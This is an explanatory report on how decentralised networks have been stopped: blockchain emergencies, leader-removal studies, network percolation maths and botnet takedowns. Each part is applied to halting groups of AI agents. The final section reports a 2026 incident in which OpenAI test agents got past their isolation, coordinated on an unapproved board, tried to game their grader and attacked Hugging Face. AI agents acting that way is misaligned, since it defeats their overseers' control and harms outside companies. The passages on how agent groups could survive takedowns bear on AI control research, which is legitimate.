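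The developers also announced that BTC Guild was switching. Other miners could then see which branch would win, and they had a financial incentive to follow. Princeton CITP argues that if thousands of small miners had held the power instead, each would probably have waited for someone else to switch first. Vitalik Buterin, later a co-founder of Ethereum, thought Bitcoin would have carried on even if the developers had done nothing. That is possible, but the old and new software would have stayed on separate branches until the remaining miners upgraded or gave up.

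Ethereum's split in 2016 was deliberate. A thief had drained the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and Buterin announced the theft on 17 June in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The thief could not withdraw the money immediately, so there was time to argue about whether to rewrite the blockchain's record and return the money. Wilcke insisted in *To fork or not to fork* (2016), on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make that decision. But the post also explained how an online vote would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the main Ethereum programs. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% in favour, and Fortune (2016) described Ethereum's developers as lobbying for the change.

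The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft was announced. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, moved to a recovery account and that roughly 85% of miners followed the altered chain. Those who refused continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic, and everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned both currencies. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), the foundation committed its resources to the altered chain and noted that most Ethereum programs would select it by default. This default was a focal point that the developers had helped to create. It could draw most of the network to the altered chain, but it could not shut down the original.

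A smaller group stopped BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain closely associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 6 October 2022, an attacker used a forged proof to withdraw 2 million units of its currency, BNB. Binance's chief executive wrote that "we have asked all validators" to suspend the chain (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Validators check transactions and add blocks on blockchains without miners. BNB Smart Chain had 26 active validators and 44 in total, in different time zones, and BNB Chain (2022) said that contacting them one by one had delayed the response. They stopped the chain that evening for several hours. They had no power over other blockchains, and more than $100 million had already moved to those, according to The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* (2022).

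The Sui blockchain comes closest to the example with 100 members. According to Sui's *Security* page, validators holding more than two thirds of the voting power must commit each block, so validators with a third of the power can block a transaction by ignoring it. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. According to ITC.ua, the attack began at 10:30 UTC and validators first refused the thief's transactions at 12:50. Once validators with more than 33% of the vote were refusing, the thief could no longer move the money that remained on Sui, while the rest of the network kept running. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* put the frozen sum at $160 million and reported that about $60 million had already left Sui.

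The validators froze the stolen funds by adding the thief's addresses to a deny list, a file that each validator loads on its own computer. A commentator quoted in Haotian's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* counted 113 validators and argued that calling them one by one would have taken too long without this ready-made tool. The commentator also believed that most validators automatically adopt the list from Sui's developers.

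The Sui Foundation told Blockworks that it could not block addresses or control validators. Blockworks was sceptical, because each validator needs a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, and may find the foundation's suggestions hard to refuse. Both accounts can be true. The software did not force the validators to obey, but the foundation had helped to coordinate the freeze, and the validators had strong reasons to go along with it.

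Returning the money required wider support than freezing it. A third of the voting power had been enough to block the thief, but the recovery transactions, like any others, needed more than two thirds. Mysten Labs, a company that develops Sui, proposed a way to move the funds without the thief's signature, but withdrew it within hours after users objected. The idea went ahead only after a vote that opened on 27 May. According to the Sui Foundation, which excluded its own stake from the count, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes.

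Other blockchains have similar tools. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (2025) examined 166 networks and found code for freezing or restricting funds in 16. VeChain, one of the 16, disputes its inclusion and says its validators can reject an address only after the community approves doing so (Protos, *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*).

An informal centre did much of the coordinating in all four cases. Developers or a foundation proposed one specific action, and a few operators or a default setting made it easy for others to follow. None of these centres had formal authority to make anyone comply, and those who refused in the Ethereum case carried on. Trust in the centre was also limited. Princeton CITP contrasts the quick repair of Bitcoin's split with the long dispute over block size. The same community could not settle that dispute because its members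 wanted different things and trusted nobody to decide for them.

The participants in these emergencies mostly shared an interest in keeping their currency valuable, and there were few enough of them to contact. Two mining pools were enough to reunite Bitcoin's split chain, and BNB Chain had 26 active validators. The OpenClaw agents had thousands of owners and didn't need a quorum to keep running, so a third of the owners could have refused to continue without stopping anyone else's agent.

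## Does removing the leaders stop an organisation?

In each of the four blockchain emergencies, a handful of developers or operators coordinated a network that officially had no leader. Removing such people could be an easy way to disable a network. Governments have long tried to defeat insurgents, terrorist groups and drug traffickers by killing, capturing or otherwise removing their leaders, a strategy called decapitation. Political scientists have studied hundreds of attempts and still disagree about how well it works.

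### What a group loses with its leader

Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, argues that terrorist leaders inspire members and manage operations. The Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement that rebelled against the Sri Lankan government in 1971 and 1987, relied on Rohana Wijeweera for both. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, recounts that the authorities captured Wijeweera in each conflict. Both times the remaining commanders failed to carry out the operations already planned, and the movement quickly lost.

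Secrecy makes a lost leader harder to replace. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, points out that written procedures would help the police as well as a successor, and that a leader who fears a coup has good reason not to train a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared no successor, and the movement's bid for power never recovered from his capture in 1992. After West German police arrested Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction, the would-be successors could either manage or preach, but not both. Survivors may also spend their time hiding instead of planning attacks, and the danger may deter people from becoming leader.

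A group that loses its leader may find a new one within days. If it splits instead, the authorities face several smaller groups, which may be harder to find. Johnston argues, however, that scattered cells struggle to organise large attacks. Supporters may also want revenge. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, cites four bus bombings that killed more than 50 people after the death of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb-maker of the Palestinian movement Hamas.

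Killing a leader also removes someone who could order a ceasefire. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, in 1999 and kept him in prison. In 2025 he called on the party to dissolve itself, with an authority no successor would have had, and the party announced that it would.

Price argues that removing a leader achieves little unless the leader matters to what the group does and is hard to replace.

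### Why the main studies disagree

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. According to Jordan's later summary in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can Al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, 53% of the groups that lost leaders collapsed, compared with 70% of the groups that never lost any. Removing leaders therefore seemed worse than doing nothing. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported in its account of the study that groups that survive may even become more lethal, because younger and more radical leaders take over.

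Price studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 and reached the opposite conclusion. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasted. Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to kill or capture leaders in guerrilla wars. When an attempt succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year, and the government was 32 points more likely to win.

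| Study | Cases | Compared with | Measure | Result for groups that lost a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Groups that never lost a leader | Collapse of the group | 53% collapsed, against 70% |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that had not lost a leader | End of the group, however late | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts, 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Failed attempts | End of the war, or government victory, in the same year | 27 and 32 points likelier |

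Part of the disagreement is about how soon a group must collapse for the removal to count as a success. Price objects that Jordan's test allowed only two years. In Price's data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within that time, so most of the removals would count as failures under a two-year test. Jordan replies that when a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused the collapse. Both objections are fair, and which time limit to use depends on whether a government wants to stop an attack next month or shorten a group's life.

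Comparing collapse rates between groups that lost a leader and groups that didn't can also mislead, because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. Suppose removals have no effect. Of 200 groups, 100 collapse after one year and 100 are still active after 20, and every group has a 5% chance each year of losing its leader. About 5 of the short-lived groups and 64 of the long-lived ones will lose a leader. Only 7% of the groups that lost a leader will have collapsed, compared with 73% of the others, so removing leaders will appear to protect groups from collapse.

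Jordan also compared groups of similar age, which reduces this distortion, but the age bands were ten years wide. Price handled the problem better by using a survival model, a method from medical research that follows each group year by year and counts a removal only from the year it happens.

The choice of groups also matters. Price generally required at least four attacks, one of them fatal, which excluded groups that had only vandalised a cash machine. Of Price's groups that lost a leader, 71% had ended by 2008, compared with 58% of the others, so the two sets of cases show opposite patterns even before any statistical modelling. Johnston's guerrilla movements did not have to have attacked civilians to be included, so they form a third population that only partly overlaps with the other two.

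Neither Jordan's comparison nor Price's fully accounts for the possibility that governments catch leaders when a group is already failing. Price checked for this by looking at groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents. These groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader in this way, which suggests that the loss itself does damage. But the evidence for that figure is weaker, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

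Johnston's comparison with failed attempts addresses the problem more directly, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, agents working for the American army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill. Of the 118 attempts Johnston studied, 46 removed the leader. The countries where attempts succeeded were similar in wealth, terrain and type of government to those where they failed, though they tended to have larger populations. If the outcome was mostly luck, any later difference between the two sets of wars was probably due to the loss of the leader.

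Failed attacks could also create a gap between successes and failures by angering people and strengthening the insurgents. Johnston therefore compared both with similar years when nobody tried to remove a leader. Successes still made a war about 28 percentage points more likely to end, while failures made little measurable difference.

Jordan objects that some groups in the failed-attempt category may have lost leaders on other occasions. Counting only the top leader may also bias the results towards success, because governments now kill many middle-ranking members too. Johnston's data stop in 2003, so they leave out many later removals that did not end the group.

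These objections limit how far Johnston's result applies, but they don't fully account for it. Together with Price's survival model, it suggests that removing leaders probably does have an effect on average. That effect falls well short of stopping most groups. In Johnston's data about 9% of campaigns ended in any given year, and adding 28 points brings that to about 37%, so most would still continue. Johnston calls decapitation useful within a larger campaign but no silver bullet. In *No Silver Bullets*, a review of Jordan's later book on the subject, Tankel similarly concludes that it is neither a cure-all nor entirely fruitless.

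### Which groups survive

Age is the condition on which Jordan and Price agree. Price estimated how much the loss of a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending:

risk multiplier = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

The multiplier falls from about 8.8 at t = 0 to about 4.2 after ten years and about 2 after twenty. By then the estimate is so uncertain that Price says there may be no effect. The article is inconsistent about whether t is the group's age or the time since the removal, but Price concludes that governments should go after leaders early in a group's life. In Jordan's data, no group that had been active for more than 40 years collapsed after losing a leader.

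Johnston found the reverse, that removals may have a larger effect in older campaigns. Jordan suspects this is because Johnston divided the campaigns only at the ten-year mark, which puts an eleven-year insurgency in the same category as a forty-year one. Johnston proposes that long wars might also exhaust people in a way that makes the loss of a leader decisive.

The studies contradict each other on size and religion. Jordan found that removing leaders rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members, while Price found that size made no difference. Jordan counted religious groups among the most resistant. In Price's data, religious groups were much less likely to end than nationalist groups overall, but almost five times as likely to end as nationalist groups after losing a leader. Price thinks this is because religious leaders interpret the doctrine for their followers, whereas Jordan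 thinks the surrounding community keeps the doctrine alive without them.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is evidence for Price's view. Its mix of Buddhism and Christian prophecies of the apocalypse needed a lot of explanation, and membership fell by more than 90% after police arrested the leader. Hamas is evidence for Jordan's view. Israel killed two of its top leaders in 2004, and the movement won the Palestinian elections in 2006. Both groups are religious, so that probably matters less than whether members can keep believing and working without their leader.

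Jordan's theory in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) is that groups survive the loss of a leader if they have a bureaucracy, meaning settled rules, an administrative staff and a clear line of succession, or if the surrounding population gives them money, recruits and shelter. Older and larger groups tend to have more bureaucracy, which could explain why they are more likely to survive losing their leaders. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders can seldom see how a secret organisation runs itself. Price measured structure only by whether a group had one leader or several, and admitted that this was a weak measure.

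Al-Qaida showed how difficult it is to judge a group from outside. Before American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, many analysts thought the organisation had become a loose movement with no real centre. Documents from bin Laden's house showed he was still closely involved in planning operations. Al-Qaida took a month and a half to name a successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who led it until an American drone killed him in 2022. Jordan had predicted that the group would survive, and Price had expected only a modest effect on a group more than twenty years old.

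### When someone else takes over the business

Like terrorist groups, drug traffickers are violent and secretive, but they work for money. Price therefore expected traffickers to replace their leaders easily, because the profits attract candidates even when the job is likely to kill them. Price cites a leaked 2010 American customs report that found that removing important traffickers had no effect on the drug trade.

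*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles, Díaz-Cayeros and Magaloni, 2015) compared Mexican municipalities where the government had captured or killed a trafficker with similar places where it had not. After the government removed a top leader, killings linked to the drug trade rose, mostly within the first six months. Murders among the general population rose too, and that increase lasted longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on the main transport routes.

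The increase in deaths fits with rivals and deputies fighting over a valuable business, and with local gangs turning to robbery and extortion once nobody restrains them. The study measured deaths, not whether organisations survived, so it doesn't contradict Price or Johnston. Removing a leader can break up a cartel and still leave the public worse off.

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot examined how a criminal network repairs itself in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014). They used Dutch police intelligence on people involved in growing cannabis, a business that needs several specialised roles. They removed people from a computer model of this network using different strategies, such as targeting those with the most contacts or those with scarce skills, and let the remaining members find replacements through their own contacts.

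The simulated network often became more efficient after an attack, because members looking for a replacement formed new and more direct links, but those links also exposed more people to one another and therefore to the police. Duijn and colleagues concluded that police should act early, before a network has reorganised, and should expect to continue for years. Although the network was real, its recovery was simulated, so the result depends on how well the model captured the way criminals find one another. Counting only the links that a removal cuts, as in the mathematics of node removal, would not have shown the recovery.

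### Iran in 2026

In 2026, the United States and Israel attacked the leadership of a whole state, Iran. On 28 February, the first day of their air campaign, they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of the country's most senior military commanders. Iran's constitution already provided for a vacancy in the supreme leader's post. The president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric took over temporarily, and in March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

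The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had also prepared by reorganising years earlier into provincial commands that could keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. Iranian forces continued to launch missiles and drones after Khamenei's death.

So far this is what Jordan's theory would predict for an organisation with written rules of succession and a large bureaucracy. But a state controls territory, taxes and an army, which few terrorist groups do, so its survival is weak evidence about theirs. The strikes also destroyed weapons and buildings, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of losing the leaders from the effect of the bombing. It is also early to judge, because most of the groups in Price's data that ended after losing a leader took more than two years to do so.

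### Would it work on AI agents?

None of these studies examined software, so applying them to AI agents is inference. The closest equivalent of a leader is a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to others without formal authority. It is reasonable to start with Price's two conditions by asking whether the coordinator matters and whether it is hard to replace.

A coordinator may matter a great deal while it is running, because it keeps track of who is doing what and may hold passwords that the others lack. But it is unlikely to have rare talents. If all the agents run on the same model, they all have the same basic skills, so the group does not have to search for another leader like Wijeweera. A different agent could take over as soon as it detected that the coordinator was gone, or a person could start a new copy.

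The new coordinator may also be able to read its predecessor's notes. Guzmán kept knowledge from his deputies out of fear, but AI agents often write down their plans and progress because they would otherwise lose track of long tasks. A group of agents may therefore have the equivalent of a bureaucracy within hours, without the years of growth Jordan describes. The group's age would then be a poor guide to how well it could survive losing its coordinator.

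A successor may not pick up everything from its predecessor's notes. Vaid's replacement agents, for example, inherited little of the cheating their predecessors had learned. Replacing a coordinator might therefore remove a bad habit even if the work continued. Deleting or editing the notes at the same time would probably damage the organisation more than removing the agent alone, since the successor would have to reconstruct the plan.

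AI agents may feel neither fear nor loyalty, in which case removing their coordinator would neither deter them nor provoke revenge. A collapse in morale like the one that emptied Aum Shinrikyo is also hard to count on. An agent might treat the missing coordinator as an obstacle to its task and look for a way round it. Two agents might still both try to take charge and issue conflicting instructions, which would disrupt the work for a while, but a shared rule about who takes over could prevent that.

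In one respect, a group of AI agents could be easier to stop by removing its leader than a group of people. Killing a guerrilla commander leaves the deputies unharmed, but a company that stops serving a model can disable the coordinator and every possible successor that depends on it. Terrorist groups have no such shared dependence, and AI agents don't have it either if they can switch models, as many OpenClaw agents could.

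The case of Öcalan suggests that, instead of removing a coordinator that other agents already follow, a controller with access to it might have it tell them to stop, and shut it down last. This would work only if the agents accepted the order, and a group that had learned to distrust unexpected instructions might not.

If removal is the only option, timing probably matters more with agents than with people. Agents could choose a successor in minutes, while a human organisation may need weeks, so removing coordinators one at a time might achieve very little. Removing several at once would at least test whether the rest can rebuild the arrangement from their notes. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026 had a loss of that kind.

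## How have computer networks without a centre been taken down?

Removing several computers from a network at once can cut the links that the remaining computers need to reach one another. Network scientists have calculated how many must be removed before this happens. Courts, police and security companies have tried to shut down real networks, including file-sharing services and botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked.

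### Random failure and targeted attack

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs and many nodes with few links.

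When the simulated network with hubs lost 5% of its nodes at random, the average distance between two nodes stayed the same, because most of the lost nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the distance. In the network without hubs, removing the best-connected nodes first had about the same effect as removing nodes at random. A map of the internet, in which each of the 6,209 nodes was a separately run network, behaved like the simulated network with hubs. Removing about 3% of its nodes, starting with the best connected, broke it into fragments.

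There is a formula for the breaking point under random removal. A large, randomly wired network holds together if a node at the end of a link has, on average, more than two links, so that there is usually a way onward as well as a way back. Following links leads to hubs more often than to other nodes, so this average is higher than the ordinary one. It equals

κ = (mean of the squared number of links) / (mean number of links)

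and the condition for holding together is κ > 2. The mathematicians Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed derived it in 1995. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, reached it independently and used it to find the breaking point. If a share f of the nodes disappears at random, each survivor keeps each of its links with probability 1 − f, and κ falls to κ(1 − f) + f. The network falls apart when this reaches 2, which happens at

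f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a random network with an average of four links per node, the mean of the squared number of links per node is 4 × 5 = 20. Dividing this by the average of four gives a κ of 5, and the network falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes. A network dominated by hubs might have a κ of 50 with the same average number of links, and would hold together until it had lost about 98% of its nodes.

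*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), by the same team, gives two reasons why removing the hubs works much faster. Hubs contribute most of the mean square, so κ drops sharply without them. The remaining nodes also lose many links at once. In a network with links distributed roughly as on the internet, the best-connected 1% of nodes hold about 22% of all link ends, so removing them removes about 22% of the other nodes' links, compared with about 1% when 1% of nodes are removed at random. Together, the two effects lower the breaking point to about 6% of nodes, compared with more than 99% for random removal.

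Barabási's textbook *Network Science* estimates both breaking points for ten real networks, including these five.

| Network | Share removed at random before it falls apart | Share removed if the best connected go first |
|---|---|---|
| Internet routers | 92% | 16% |
| Email contacts | 92% | 4% |
| Protein interactions | 88% | 6% |
| Power grid | 61% | 20% |
| Scientific citations | 96% | 76% |

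The citation network survives even a targeted attack for a long time because it has so many links. The internet estimate is higher than the 3% Albert and colleagues found, but it is based on a map of individual routers rather than separately run networks.

All these calculations assume that no node replaces a lost link. That assumption is reasonable for a power grid during a storm, but not for criminals or software that look for new contacts, as the simulated Dutch cannabis growers did. If the survivors repair their links after each removal, κ returns to roughly its old level, and an attacker who works slowly might have to remove nearly every node. The attacker also has to know which nodes are hubs, and identifying the driver nodes doesn't help, since they tend not to be hubs.

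### Napster, Gnutella and BitTorrent

Users of Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, copied songs directly from each other's computers, but they relied on a central index on the company's servers to find out who had which song. Record companies sued, an American appeals court largely sided with them in February 2001, and Napster switched off the service that July. The songs were still on millions of home computers, but without the index, Napster's users could no longer find them.

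Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central index. Each user's program passed a search to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. AOL, which owned the company that wrote the program, withdrew it almost immediately, but people had already downloaded copies. Other programmers wrote software that could join the same network. In 2010 an American court ordered the company behind LimeWire, the most popular of these programs, to disable the program's file-sharing functions, but other Gnutella programs kept working.

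This resilience requires extra links. *Network Science* gives the example of a hub with six followers, which needs only six links. Adding six more between the followers lets them stay in contact without the hub, at twice the cost. Similarly, because Gnutella had no central index, a single search could generate traffic on thousands of computers.

BitTorrent, released in 2001, was only partly decentralised. Its users exchanged pieces of a file directly, but they found the file through a website and found one another through a server called a tracker. Each site or tracker was a hub for only some of the traffic. Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay, the best-known site, in May 2006, but it was back within days. By then, newer BitTorrent programs could share the tracker's work among users' own computers. No single court order could shut down all of BitTorrent, although courts could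 still close individual sites.

### Conficker

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, went through a similar change of design. In the simplest kind, every computer takes instructions from one server, and police can stop new instructions by seizing it. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the computers pass instructions to one another. Defenders often respond by sinkholing, which means redirecting the computers' messages to servers that the defenders run.

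The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, the infected computers looked for instructions at a new set of internet addresses, and the worm's author needed to control only one of them to send instructions. Two dozen technology companies formed the Conficker Working Group with universities and institutes to block the addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*). The group needed help from the registries that manage domain names, the readable part of an internet address.

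Conficker's author responded in early 2009 with a version that drew on 50,000 new domain names a day, across the domains of more than 100 countries and territories. Blocking 99% of them would have left 500 open every day. This version also began to use peer-to-peer communication, according to the *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. Another version became active in April on already infected computers. It deleted itself in May but left the peer-to-peer network in place, so blocking domain names had not closed every channel of communication.

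Nearly everyone interviewed for a review of the Conficker Working Group's effort thought it had kept the worm's author from using the botnet, according to *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011). iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reported that the group's biggest failure was not being able to clean the infected machines. Millions were still infected more than two years after the worm appeared, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011). Because most of the botnet remained, the defenders had to keep blocking domain names for as long as infected computers kept checking for instructions.

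### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords from an estimated 500,000 to 1 million infected computers, and the FBI blamed it for losses of more than $100 million. Its designers had prepared for a takedown. The infected computers normally communicated peer-to-peer, but if they lost contact, they could fall back on a list of 1,000 domain names that changed every week (Shadowserver Foundation, 2014). Closing only one of these channels would have left the criminals with the other.

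The defenders therefore acted on both, starting on 30 May 2014. American court orders allowed them to redirect the infected computers to substitute servers, and police seized fallback domain names under five of the six endings that the botnet used, all except Russia's .ru according to Shadowserver's list. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, lists police forces from 12 countries (including the United States) and 15 companies and other private organisations that had helped.

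The department told the court that by July all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But owners and internet providers had reduced the number of infected computers by only 31%. A random network with four links per node breaks apart only after losing 75% of its nodes, so losing 31% would leave the rest well connected. The defenders succeeded by capturing the channels, even though most of the malware was still installed.

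On 10 July, less than six weeks after the takeover, Krebs on Security (2014) reported that spam emails were spreading a new version of the malware. Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* (2014) reported that the new version relied on central servers and a new list of domain names, while the old network remained in the defenders' hands. A commentator in Vigilance Security Magazine said the new botnet was a fraction of the old one's size but still growing. The criminals were therefore rebuilding through new infections, with a design that was easier to attack. The United States had charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, as an administrator of the original botnet, but could not arrest him in Russia.

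### Emotet

The operators of the Emotet botnet infected computers and sold other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to them. The botnet ran on several hundred servers around the world, which performed different tasks. This made it decentralised in Baran's strict sense, with many hubs but no full mesh. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reported that Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners had spent nearly two years mapping the servers.

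In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers and redirected the victims' computers to machines run by the police, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They then went further than the defenders had with GameOver Zeus. Infected computers still accepted updates from the captured servers, so the police sent one that deactivated the malware, according to Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021).

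Emotet came back in November 2021, ten months after the takedown, when computers infected with TrickBot, another criminal network, began installing a new version of it. TrickBot's operators had been among Emotet's customers. They still had their own hijacked computers and had reason to want their supplier back. The takedown had deactivated every reachable copy of Emotet, but demand for it remained, as did the people who knew how to rebuild it.

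### Sality

The most recent large case is Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that criminals had used since 2003, lately to steal cryptocurrency. Muncaster (2026), in *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*, cites Europol's figures of more than 1 million infected machines at its peak and more than 11 million internet addresses over its lifetime. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports the larger figure as 11 million devices, but one device can use many addresses over the years. Neither figure gives the botnet's size when it was disrupted. The security company CrowdStrike says only that the operator could send malware to more than 15,000 machines.

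On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike cut computers infected with Sality off from their operator, while authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domain names linked to it. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) attributes the success to two old weaknesses. Sality's computers did not check who joined the network, so the defenders could join it and replace the contacts on the computers' lists with their own servers. The operator also had no practical way to update the network's communication rules, which had not changed in 20 years.

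CrowdStrike first attacked the "super peers", the publicly reachable machines through which the others communicated. Albert and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on hubs, but the theory assumes that the computers will not rebuild their links. CrowdStrike prevented them from doing so by filling the contact lists with its own servers.

The Sality takedown left malware active on the victims' computers. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the operation in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Shadowserver was still working with internet providers to find the victims. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable. That may be true of the old network, but officials had not named its operator, and Kapko's report appeared only two days after the operation, too early to tell whether the operator would build another.

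A botnet's successor can also come from someone other than its original operators. *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the United States, Canada and Germany acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had together infected at least 3 million devices. One of them, Kimwolf, had spread unusually fast until a security company publicly disclosed the flaw it was using. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several rivals then copied its methods and competed for the same devices.

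### Shared dependencies

The successful defenders looked for something the infected machines shared, such as a set of domain names, a group of servers or a way of receiving updates. This replaced a minimal cut set of perhaps a million computers with one of a few courts, registries, hosting companies and security firms. But each of these could be essential. A registry that refused to block Conficker's names could have let the worm's author reach the infected machines.

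Timing mattered because these networks had more than one channel. If the defenders had closed GameOver Zeus' peer-to-peer channel in May and its fallback names in June, the criminals could have used the names in the meantime to send new instructions. Acting together took long preparation. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the weeks before the operation.

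The defenders were much better at taking control away from the criminals than at cleaning computers or preventing new botnets. How much the remaining infections matter depends on the goal. A bank customer is safer once stolen passwords no longer reach the thief, even if the malware is still on the computer. Conficker's defenders, however, had to keep up their work for years because computers stayed infected.

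### Where the comparison with AI fails

A botnet can run on almost any device, and most of Kimwolf's 2 million devices were cheap television boxes and smart TVs. Large AI models need expensive hardware, such as the $30,000 of equipment that OpenClaw's documentation recommended. Fewer places can run such a model, so its copies should be easier to find than botnet infections. This helps less against agents that use a hosted model, which all depend on the model's provider.

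Other differences make AI agents harder to stop. Sality's computers followed the same rules for 20 years and could not detect that their new contacts belonged to a security company. An agent that loses contact with others might notice, look for another channel and warn any agents it can still reach. GameOver Zeus' operators needed nearly six weeks to launch a replacement, whereas agents might respond within minutes. A takedown in stages would therefore be riskier against agents than against a botnet. If the agents rebuilt links, an attacker would also need to remove more nodes than the percolation formulas predict.

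Cutting communications also achieves less against AI agents than against hijacked computers, which cannot start a new attack for their operator without orders. Agents can carry on alone.

Botnet defenders also had the support of the law and the victims. The owners of the infected computers had not agreed to the infection and generally wanted it gone, so courts could authorise a takedown without depriving them of anything they wanted to keep. Most OpenClaw owners installed their agents on purpose and would probably object to losing them. In this respect they are like BitTorrent's users, who replaced the trackers and websites that the authorities closed.

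## What happened when OpenAI's agents organised themselves in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI built a network that nobody had asked for. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got past the restrictions. About 1,200 of them shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

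Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They had six days at OpenAI and more text than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that this analysis probably contains errors and may make the agents look better coordinated than they were.

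### Why the agents looked for one another

Many of the agents had an impossible task. Each had to break into a program by using one particular flaw, and in some of the programs that flaw could not be used to break in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Each agent also had a budget that limited how long it could work before handing in an answer, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

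On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a message board by posting a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board had started about five hours earlier, but the agent did not know about it, and the earlier board stayed much smaller. The agents often understood terse messages at once, perhaps because they had so much in common. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

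The agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of getting the automated grader to pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they did not submit them because they expected the grader to check how each agent had found its answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have had full marks almost immediately. Their false belief was on a shared board, and it determined the direction of most of the group's work. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways round the nonexistent check, and they passed the mistake on to newcomers.

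The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this search, to look for details of the grader in the company's private data. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds dropped their other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

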